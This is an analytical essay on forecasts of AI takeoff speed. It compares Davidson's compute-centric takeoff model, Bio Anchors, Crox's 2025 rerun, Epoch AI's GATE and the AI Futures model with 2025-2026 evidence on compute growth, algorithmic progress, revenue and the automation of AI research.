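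A toy version shows where that speed-up of about 2.5 comes from. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and let progress run at a speed of 1/x. At the start of takeoff, x is 0.8 and progress is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. When only a tenth of the tasks are left, it is ten times as fast. Going from 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1, but 0.8²/2, or 0.32, at a speed of 1/x, which is a speed-up of 2.5. Most of the time saved comes near the end, so the feedback should be hard to see when takeoff begins.

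The best-known figure, a median of about three years, comes from a Monte Carlo analysis that ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from Davidson's ranges. He redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which makes takeoff faster still.

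Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. He raised the probability of takeoffs shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and lengthened the other takeoffs to allow for the practical difficulty of gathering data and deploying AI. The table shows the time from 20% to 100% automation in years.

| Percentile | Model, whole economy | Davidson's own view, whole economy | Davidson's own view, software and hardware research |
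|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |

Davidson expected takeoff to last longer in AI research than in the wider economy because it would start earlier. By the time AI could do a fifth of the tasks in the economy, he expected it to be doing more than a fifth of AI research work, and progress would already have sped up.

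His date for full automation appears as both 2043 and 2040. The median of the Monte Carlo runs is 2043, with a 10% chance of full automation by 2029 or 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The 2040 date comes from a single run with every input at its best guess. That run initially gives 2044, but developers can often get the performance of a larger model by letting a smaller one work on a problem for longer, and including this brings the date forward by about five years, to around 2040. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives different figures, a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, so differences of a few years between quoted figures don't mean much.

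The training requirement is similarly ambiguous. The figure of 1e36 FLOP in the written summary is based on 2020 algorithms, while the interactive version of the model uses 2022 algorithms, as does Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Two years of algorithmic progress change the requirement by a factor of 1.7 at the rate Davidson assumed, or by a factor of nine if algorithms improve threefold a year.

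Davidson raised Cotra's distribution of requirements by one order of magnitude, because full automation is a higher bar than TAI, and cut the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low from 10% to 4%. With the same starting distribution, his median is about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

### Whether AI can do a fifth of the work

Davidson counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI can perform it, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task, though no one needs to have been replaced yet.

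The tasks are cognitive, meaning anything a person does with the brain or could in principle do remotely. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI that could do 20% of the tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

No survey directly measures the share of tasks that AI automates. Davidson inferred it for early 2023 from estimates of AI's annual revenue, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Automating 1% of tasks should be worth about $500 billion, so he concluded that the share was below 1%.

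The same check gives a similar answer for 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's was above $40 billion. Together that is about a fifth of the $500 billion that corresponds to 1% of tasks, and about a hundredth of the $10 trillion for 20%. These figures leave out other developers and understate what AI is worth to its users. Revenue also lags behind capability, since Davidson's test gives organisations a year to adapt and the best models of 2026 are only months old. But if AI had been able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work for a year or more, companies would probably not have passed up nearly all of the profit.

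Surveys show AI adoption rising steadily from a low level. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A firm counts as an adopter whether AI does one task in a thousand or half of them, so neither survey measures the percentage of tasks that AI does. But the surveys make it unlikely that AI had already taken over a large share of work in most firms.

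In programming, where AI adoption has gone furthest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). The takeoff model's formula would imply such a gap when AI does some tasks and people still do the rest, because faster coding doesn't speed up testing, design or the search for users. Davidson's test is about how many of those other tasks AI could take over if companies reorganised around it, which the results can't show.

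The whole economy has therefore very probably not reached the 20% mark. It's harder to say whether it has reached 1% or 6%.

### Automation inside AI companies

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, because code provides plenty of training data, and researchers know their own tasks well and face no regulators or suspicious customers when they change how they work. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives a conservative figure of 20% and a somewhat aggressive figure of 40% for the share of AI research that AI would be doing when it could do 20% of tasks in the economy.

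In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and noted this as a limitation.

Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, and a task that a person must supervise is only partly automated, so the 26% is not a measurement on his scale. The index also covers only Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to use its own product heavily. Even within Anthropic, the share of code Claude writes is very different from the share of work it leads. The company said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it had merged in May.

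The speed of the rise is also hard to fit to the takeoff model. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as the measured trends imply, it grows about fourfold in six months. In the model's best-guess scenario, a fourfold increase takes AI from automating nothing to automating about 5% of tasks, and reaching 20% takes a 100-fold increase from the same starting point. The index may have jumped because Anthropic's staff learned to hand over larger pieces of work, or because the models became reliable enough to make this worthwhile. If the index does track capability, automation at first rises much faster with effective compute than Davidson assumed.

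Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. If the 26% of the work that AI leads were fully automated, Davidson's formula would give a speed-up by a factor of 1.35 to 2.5. The finding rules out only factors of 2 or more, and it would also be expected if the fully automated share were far smaller.

OpenAI claimed a capability rather than giving a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. A system that needs that much help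 saves some labour, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what fraction of a research team's work consists of well-defined tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran a test from outside the companies. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please on a question they have already answered. Still, the agents' being better at engineering than at research judgement agrees with OpenAI's description of an intern, and it suggests that research judgement would be among the tasks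 left for people when AI has taken over most of the others.

All this supports Davidson's view that AI research would be automated ahead of the wider economy, but it isn't yet strong evidence about how long takeoff lasts. If one did accept 26% as the start of takeoff in research, his median of five years would put full automation of that research in 2031, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2027 to 2051.

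### How strongly better software speeds up research

The figure of 1.25 for software matters most once AI can do all the research. If the number of chips then stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are 2.4 times as many researchers to do it, so it takes about 84% as long. Each later doubling is faster still, so progress keeps accelerating without new hardware.

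If the figure were exactly 1, every doubling would take equally long, and if it were lower, each would take longer than the last. Davidson gave about a 65% chance to a temporary acceleration, with each doubling taking less time than the last, which he called a software-only singularity. This acceleration depends on extra AI researchers being about as useful as the first ones, and on having enough computing power for their experiments.

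A developer with enough chips to do 1e36 FLOP in four months could do about 1e29 FLOP per second. If each copy of the finished model needs 1e16 FLOP per second, those chips could run ten trillion copies, while Davidson counted only tens of thousands of people working on software for the leading models.

His value of 1.25 is cautious. Most measurements he knew of showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Bio Anchors and assumed 2.5 years for transformative AI. The historical data fitted a value nearer 2.5, which he roughly halved. Epoch AI later also estimated the returns to software research to be above 1.

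Research effort has grown too, so faster measured progress doesn't by itself mean higher returns. Under the model's assumptions, the growth rate of efficiency equals the growth rate of cumulative research multiplied by the returns. These rates are continuous, so threefold a year counts as 110%. If methods improve threefold a year, the returns are 4.4 if research effort grows 25% a year, as Davidson assumed for the period after wake-up, and 1.25 if it grows 2.4-fold a year.

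The estimate of returns therefore depends mainly on what counts as research effort. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. If effort means chips for experiments, and it grew at that pace across the industry, the returns are only 0.78, and each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before. If effort means mainly people, whose numbers grew far more slowly, the returns are well above 1. The same record of progress fits either a runaway acceleration or a gradual slowdown, depending on whether chips or researchers were scarce. More precise measurements of algorithmic efficiency won't settle this, but an experiment could help, such as giving equally staffed research teams very different amounts of computing power.

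### Whether the world has woken up

Wake-up is easier to look for, because investors leave records of their spending. In early 2023 Davidson estimated that the world spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, and probably more than $20 billion of that is for research and training.

AI investment in 2026 was also growing faster than Davidson expected. His model has worldwide spending on AI computation rise by about 26% a year after wake-up. He based his growth rates on the expansion of munitions production in wartime and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though capital spending includes buildings and ordinary cloud computing.

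The model predicts that after wake-up, the largest training run will take a rapidly growing share of the world's chips, so that spending on it rises almost fourfold a year. The measured rate was only 2.4-fold, and companies put much of their new computing power into experiments and serving customers instead. The model accounts separately for training and running AI systems, but it treats the growth of the largest run as the main route to new capabilities.

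The trigger also came early. AI that could do 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year, and the revenue figures are far lower. Even the footnote's 3% would mean $1.5 trillion. Either AI can already do far more than companies use it for, or investors are paying for what they expect it to do later. The second explanation fits the surveys better. It also means a disappointment could reduce spending, whereas wake-up in the model is permanent.

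An early wake-up brings the start of takeoff forward but may make takeoff longer. One of Davidson's main routes to a takeoff of less than a year is a sudden shift of the world's chips into a single training run. Developers that scale up before AI can do 20% of tasks have less room left for such a jump.

### Four orders of magnitude without any feedback

The effect of faster growth on takeoff is simple to work out if one leaves AI's own contribution aside. Bio Anchors has effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. At that rate, four orders of magnitude take

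4 / log₁₀(2.5) = 10 years

Measured growth was much faster. Even if training runs stop getting longer, physical compute grows about 3.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year. Together they make effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, which would cross the same gap in just under four years. That is shorter than the five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, which includes help from AI.

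A takeoff of three or four years would therefore not show that the feedback he modelled was happening, since bigger budgets and ordinary progress could explain it. If the feedback were as strong as in his simulations and shortened takeoff by the same factor of 2.5, takeoff would last about a year and a half.

Physical compute would grow 141-fold over those four years. Chips that improve 1.35-fold a year per dollar would provide a factor of about three, so spending on the largest run would have to rise 44-fold. If the first AI able to do 20% of tasks came from a $5 billion training run, the last run would cost about $220 billion, close to the ceiling in Bio Anchors. Developers could therefore cross a gap of this size about once at the mid-2020s rate of growth, if the gap begins soon. If 20% automation turns out to need a $50 billion run, the money would run out partway, and better algorithms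 or economic growth produced by AI would have to close the rest of the gap.

### Disputes over the size of the gap

These calculations all use four orders of magnitude, but Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible. His evidence was indirect and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that getting from 20% to 100% of tasks might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Models also looked likely to master some language tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and jobs differ from each other more than tests do.

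Comparisons between brains suggest a much smaller gap. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which probably couldn't do 20% of human tasks however well they were trained. A model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs about ten times the compute, so the gap might be a single order of magnitude. Differences in brain size among humans also suggest a small gap. A brain 10% bigger goes with about five extra IQ points, and extrapolating "heroically", in Davidson's word, to a brain ten times bigger gives about 120 extra points.

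Davidson's main reply to the argument from brains is that it measures all intelligence on a single scale. Machines have always been far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others. He estimates that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of cognitive tasks by using its memory and speed and by doing tasks with checkable answers, and still be far from automating them all.

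Evidence from 2026 favours this reply. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every research-level problem in FrontierMath, while in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents with strong engineering skills couldn't satisfy the authors. One would expect such uneven abilities if the gap is wide, but they are a poor guide to its exact width because nobody knows how much more compute the weaker abilities need.

The difficulty of automating only part of a job is an argument for the opposite conclusion. It is hard to automate a fifth of somebody's job because the parts depend on each other and the work is organised around one person who knows the context. Firms usually take decades to reorganise around a new technology. If AI improves too fast for them to do so, systems good enough to do part of a job without much reorganisation may be nearly good enough to do all of it. The coding study fits this argument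 fairly well, because large gains on one part of the work led to only small gains in what people finally used.

The gap also depends on the training requirement, which Davidson ranked as the most important input for takeoff speed. If full automation needs only a few orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, the gap from 20% to 100% must be even smaller. When he reran the analysis with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date moved to 2033. He found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without a requirement of at least 1e38 FLOP.

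For a fixed requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because AI that can help with research arrives sooner. In Davidson's simulations, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

### One percentage for everything

Davidson chose the compute requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, and the program sets the other milestones by a fixed rule based on the gap between those two. As a result, evidence about only the hardest tasks also changes the model's requirements for easy ones. With the best-guess inputs, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 4e30 FLOP. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, and the 20% requirement stays the same. The gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, the requirement for 5% falls to about 3e29 FLOP, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier.

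Davidson defended the rule by arguing that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above 20%, they probably do below it too. The rule is reasonable as a default, but it makes the date of wake-up a poor test of the model, because the date depends partly on a curve that he chose for convenience and said he expected to differ from the real one. The curve also starts too late. In the best-guess scenario, AI can't automate any task with less than 1e30 FLOP of effective compute, yet Grok 4 had about 1.2e29 FLOP and people were already paying tens of billions of dollars a year for models of its generation.

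A more basic objection is that the economy has no fixed list of tasks. As AI takes over some, people invent others, so AI that could do everything people were paid for in 2020 might still leave plenty of work in 2035. Davidson proposed including the new tasks in the training requirement and assuming that automated tasks lose importance faster. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to predict. His median takeoff of three years leaves little time for new kinds of work to appear, so the objection mainly affects the longer takeoffs in his distribution.

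He also argued that a sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves from its present level to full automation. This works for calculating how fast effective compute grows, but less well for observation, because an arbitrary scale has no 20% mark that an observer could recognise. Anthropic's index, the Census Bureau's question and the revenue of AI companies all gave different figures for automation in the same summer, and the model has no rule for choosing among them.

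## The models rerun with measured inputs

Because the inputs interact, the size of each miss doesn't show how the misses together changed the forecast date. Rerunning the model with measured values is a more direct check. John Crox did this with Davidson's takeoff model in a 2025 report card. Scott Alexander cites it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain why the Open Philanthropy dates came out so late. In Crox's rerun, full automation moves from 2040 to late 2028. Measured growth in compute and algorithms accounts for at most about half of the shift. The rest comes from his guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate.

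### Two changes to the takeoff model

Crox first changed the growth rates to match data from Epoch AI, which showed that each year training compute grew four- to fivefold and algorithms became three times as efficient. The takeoff model calculates both rates from yearly growth in other quantities, so he had to adjust those instead. He then lowered the training requirement.

| Setting | Original | Crox |
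|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of chips used for training | 55% | 150% |
| The same, after wake-up | 110% | 150% |
| Growth in inputs to hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Growth in inputs to software research | about 18% | 140% |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Requirement for full automation, 2022 algorithms | 1e36 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |

He worked backwards to get the software figure of 140% growth a year, rather than counting researchers or chips. With returns of 1.25, research inputs have to grow 2.4-fold a year for efficiency to triple, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He did not change spending on chips as a share of the world economy, because the AI boom had not yet led to much more chip production.

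The two changes give these dates for full automation:

| | Original growth rates | Growth rates from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2e32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

The share of the shift that comes from the inputs depends on the order of the changes. If the growth rates change first, they bring the date forward by five or six years, about half of the total. If the requirement changes first, the new growth rates bring the date forward by only three or four more years, about a third of the total.

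The model caps training at 10% of the world's chips, which affects the input-only date of late 2034. At the original settings, training reaches the cap around 2029, after which physical compute grows only about 25% a year. Crox's list of changes doesn't include the cap, and at his faster rate training would reach it around 2025. So the rerun doesn't sustain the measured growth in compute for long, and it may understate the effect of the inputs alone.

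The other detail is that the model may compound growth continuously, which would have the opposite effect and make Crox's dates earlier than the measured trends justify. Davidson described the training share as tripling every year after wake-up, and the setting for this is 110%, which is a tripling only with continuous compounding (e^1.1 is about 3). Crox read his own 150% setting as a 2.5-fold increase a year, but compounded continuously it would be 4.5-fold. His software setting would make algorithms nearly six times as efficient each year instead of three times.

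### What the systems of 2024 could automate

Crox estimated that AI companies could have automated between 1% and 10% of their research tasks with the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He took 2.5% as his central value and acknowledged that it was hard to ground in data. He relied partly on METR's tests. In one set, published in November 2024, the leading models scored about as well as human experts on research engineering problems when both had roughly four hours, but people improved more than the models when given longer. He also cited interviews in which AI researchers expected near-term automation to come from software engineering rather than from inventing hypotheses.

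As a sanity check, Crox considered what researchers would pay. Automating 1% of the job of somebody earning $500,000 a year is worth about $5,000 a year, or roughly $400 a month. Crox thought researchers would pay at least that much for help with their core tasks. But a tool can be worth $400 a month because it makes a person faster at everything, without fully automating any task.

To convert 2.5% into a training requirement, he estimated the effective compute of 2024 systems at about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, using public data on Meta's Llama 3.1 and inferring the size of the closed models from their prices. In Davidson's central estimates, going from 1% to 20% automation takes 100 times as much effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 10,000 times as much. Full automation would therefore require 1e33 FLOP if a system with 1e27 FLOP can do 1% of the tasks, or about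 2e32 FLOP if it can already do 2.5%.

The observation conflicts with the original model, in which AI can't automate anything until effective compute reaches about 1e30 FLOP. But a single point near the bottom of the curve doesn't determine where the top is. Lowering the whole curve would resolve the conflict, but the curve could also start lower and still end at 1e36, which would mean that the easy tasks are easier than Davidson thought and the hard ones just as hard. Going from 2.5% to 20% takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude on Crox's curve, which would leave 7.6 between 20% and 100%, within the range of one to eight that Davidson considered plausible.

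This method gives unstable results when applied to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On Crox's curve, a system at 1% needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach full automation, and one at 26% needs about 3.4. Effective compute grows only roughly fourfold in six months, so the February figure implies a total requirement at least 100 times higher than the August figure does. If the index measured Crox's quantity, his 2.5% figure for 2024 was also too high. The index probably measures something else, because it counts work done under supervision, but no better series exists.

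### Four growth rates and two requirements

Crox and Alexander give different figures for the predicted and actual growth of effective compute. Crox reports growth of 2.5-fold a year in the original takeoff model and about 12-fold in the data. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth and that the true figure was 10.7-fold.

The observed rates differ only in rounding and in the choice of trend. Both accounts assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. The table in Alexander's post multiplies that by 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, while Crox multiplies it by about four. Using the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020 gives a combined rate of 15-fold a year.

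The 3.6 in Alexander's account of the forecast is probably a mistake, because he gives the same number for measured physical compute. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed growth of 1.4-fold in spending, 1.3-fold in FLOP per dollar and 1.3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to about 2.4, close to Crox's 2.5. A figure near 3.6 would fit only her projection for 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to grow much faster.

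This table shows how long it would take to get from 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2024 to each requirement at a constant rate, with no help from AI.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Years to 1e36 FLOP | Years to 2e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | original takeoff model | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| 3.6-fold | forecast rate as given by Alexander | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| 10.7-fold | observed rate as given by Alexander | 8.7 | 5.1 |
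| 12-fold | observed rate used by Crox | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 15-fold | fivefold compute, threefold algorithms | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The choice among the observed rates makes at most a year's difference. The time needed depends on orders of magnitude per year, and growth measured that way was 2.7 times faster than the model had assumed. Crox described AI as scaling five times faster, which is about the ratio of the annual growth factors, 12 and 2.5.

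Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters more than any of this. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, which is now Epoch AI's best guess, and physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute reaches 1e36 FLOP by about 2030 with the requirement unchanged.

### Whether algorithmic progress was the main error

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. He writes that correcting two parameters, compute growth and algorithmic progress, would have brought the forecast in line with current opinion, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have come very close. He cites as evidence Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers, which he says gives 2030.

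Crox's figures don't support this. The inputs alone give a date of late 2034, and the earlier dates also depend on lowering the training requirement by a factor of 5,000. The 2030 figure is Crox's mean across three scenarios that differ in their requirements as well as their growth rates.

The diagnosis holds up better for Bio Anchors itself. In the rough version of Cotra's forecast, effective compute passes the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP in about 2045. Reaching the spending ceiling ten years sooner doesn't change that date, because spending already reaches the ceiling in about 2042, though effective compute would pass the less demanding anchors earlier. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and nothing else changes, effective compute passes the same median in about 2032.

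With both corrections, it starts from Grok 4, grows 15-fold a year and passes in early 2030. The last training run would cost about $200 billion, close to the ceiling. These calculations leave out Cotra's limit on total algorithmic gains. An improvement of roughly 500,000-fold by 2032 might exceed that limit, which would make the dates later.

So Alexander is probably right about which input contributed most to the error in Cotra's median, although the rerun he cites used Davidson's model instead of hers. Davidson's requirement for full automation is about 30 times higher than Cotra's medium-horizon median, and his cap on the share of the world's chips used for training takes effect sooner.

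A rerun can show only how sensitive a model is to its inputs. The takeoff model assumes that effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do, and it would produce a date from correct growth rates even if that assumption were false. The new date's agreement with current opinion is weak evidence for the model, since people who expect advanced AI around 2030 have mostly been looking at the same trends. Changing one number in hindsight also may not give the forecast Cotra would have made. If she had used a faster rate in 2020 and got a median of 2032, she might have looked harder at her other assumptions and changed some of those too.

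### Crox's scenarios so far

Crox calculated his three scenarios in spreadsheets because the interactive model was hard to adjust precisely. The calculations leave out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation.

In the central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress from threefold to 2.25-fold. AI can do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. The aggressive scenario starts from 10% automation in 2024, narrows the gap between 1% and 100% automation to 4.5 orders of magnitude, keeps growth at its current pace and reaches full automation by the end of 2026. The conservative scenario starts from 1%, widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude, slows growth sharply and reaches full automation in 2035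 or 2036, as Crox gives different years in different passages.

His central scenario also had revenue at the leading AI companies rising three- to tenfold by the end of 2025. It did, though near the bottom of the range. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). He also expected that by then Anthropic would reach AI Safety Level 3, the tier of its safety policy for substantially more dangerous models, and either announce this or withhold the models. Anthropic applied that tier's protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025 and released it. Nobody measured the share of research tasks that AI could have done in December 2025.

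Crox's markers for the end of 2026 can be scored only provisionally in October. Investment surged as he predicted. If Anthropic's index is accepted as a measure of research automation, its 26% exceeds his 20%. He also expected consumer products to fall further behind the best internal models, as companies turned towards internal development and business customers for financial reasons and to avoid public exposure. OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction, but the company acted because of internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

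His prediction that certain industries would see mass layoffs directly attributed to AI looks wrong so far. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen has a title beginning *No Widespread Displacement*, though it found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Regulation has also been looser than he expected. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

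Revenue did not grow tenfold or more during 2025, as the aggressive scenario predicted, and there is no sign of full automation three months before that scenario's deadline. The conservative scenario's spending forecast appears too low. It puts the cost of the data centres for the models of 2035 at about $15 billion, but Amazon's New Carlisle site was already worth more than $40 billion in 2026, based on Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt.

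However, its training requirement of 1e35 FLOP could still be right. At 12-fold yearly growth, effective compute would reach that level in 2032. Much of the scenario's delay comes from assuming that inputs grow slowly, and they have already grown faster than it assumed. Even someone who expects a requirement this high would therefore now get an earlier date than Crox's.

### GATE keeps the requirement and replaces the investors

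Epoch AI, which had written the code for Davidson's model, published a successor to it, *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in 2025. Like Davidson's model, GATE combines Cotra's framework with earlier economic models of automation, such as one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In both models, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

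The main change is in how people decide to invest. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained that Davidson's model hard-coded rules for economic decisions, with parameters its makers thought sensible. At extreme settings, the rules produced unreasonable behaviour. In GATE, people choose investment to get the best outcome they can, as is usual in economic models. They may be unsure whether full automation is possible, so they might invest early partly to find out whether automation keeps rising with compute.

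GATE also includes adjustment costs. Spending twice as much on a power station or a chip factory doesn't finish it in half the time. Erdil thought such limits might determine the pace once AI's growth required the whole economy to expand.

The default requirement stayed at about 1e36 FLOP. Erdil doubted that it could be much above 1e40, because evolution produced the human brain with a comparable amount of computation. He said that with the defaults, full automation takes perhaps 10 or 15 years, while large economic effects begin within three or four. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) reports 2034 for GATE's median settings. Crox got about the same year from the takeoff model when he changed only the inputs. He and Epoch AI used much the same data on compute and algorithms, and their largest visible disagreement is over the requirement.

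Erdil warned against treating GATE as a predictive model. He thought it was useful instead for exposing inconsistent beliefs, such as accepting fast growth in every input while expecting automation to take many decades.

He also questioned whether progress measured on language models carries over to general AI at the same rate. Progress can't have been threefold a year for long. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP with recent algorithms, then 30 years earlier it would have taken about 2e50, or two billion times Cotra's estimate of the compute used by all of evolution. Erdil suggested that fast progress began only when developers started scaling up compute, perhaps because researchers need compute for experiments. Progress would then slow when growth in spending slows, which he expected by about 2030 at current rates. A rerun that extends both measured trends leaves out this possible slowdown.

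### The AI Futures model replaces the brain

Epoch AI's earlier Direct Approach model has the same kinds of components as Bio Anchors, with adjustable settings for investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but it takes the compute requirement from a different source. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* departs further from Bio Anchors. It still uses effective compute and diminishing returns to research, but the group estimates the requirement by extrapolating METR time horizons and guessing what horizon a system would need to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group argued that, by 2025, trends in what AI could do were better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

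Davidson had treated AI research as a long list of tasks, of which AI does a growing percentage. The new model instead tracks AI's skill at coding, which makes experiments quicker to carry out, and its research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Scarce computing power for experiments limits how much even perfect coding can help, so the later stages depend mainly on taste. The model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson had tried to include at least in part. The group thought these omissions made the slower takeoffs in its results too slow.

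The group's own revision shows how much a model's structure can matter. With median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 in its previous model to December 2031. About two of the five years came from new parameter estimates and slower projected growth in compute and staff. Another two came from modeling a smaller AI speedup to research before coding is fully automated. The old model had unintentionally omitted any increase in the difficulty of further software progress, and it also contained a bug. The remaining year came from including the computing power needed for experiments.

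The shape assumed for the time-horizon trend has a similar effect. In the published model, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. With one forecaster's settings, replacing that curve with exponential growth moves the predicted date for full automation of coding five years later, to 2034. If the exponential version uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date becomes 2030. The same forecaster worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to test on people.

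## How the authors revised their own forecasts

Cotra moved her forecast earlier long before anyone reran the models. In August 2022, two years after finishing the draft of Bio Anchors, she put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The new numbers were her personal probabilities, not the output of a corrected model, and she expected them to be volatile.

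Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds (from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65). This means she thought everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050 the factor was only 1.5. She also implied a 10% chance by about 2026, though in the comments she said she was tempted to move that to 2027 or 2028.

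### More new thinking than new evidence

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting AI developers could build the AI scientists. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. One commenter objected that researchers' labour may not be what limits progress, since many experiments are limited by computing power, which automating researchers doesn't increase.

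Her second reason, which follows from her first, is that the earliest transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently. She had given long training horizons a lot of weight because she thought a transformative model would need this ability, and in 2022 she saw little sign that it could be trained with little compute. But programming has vast amounts of training data, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed experiments behind it. A model trained on short tasks could therefore speed up AI research first, and efficient learning could come later.

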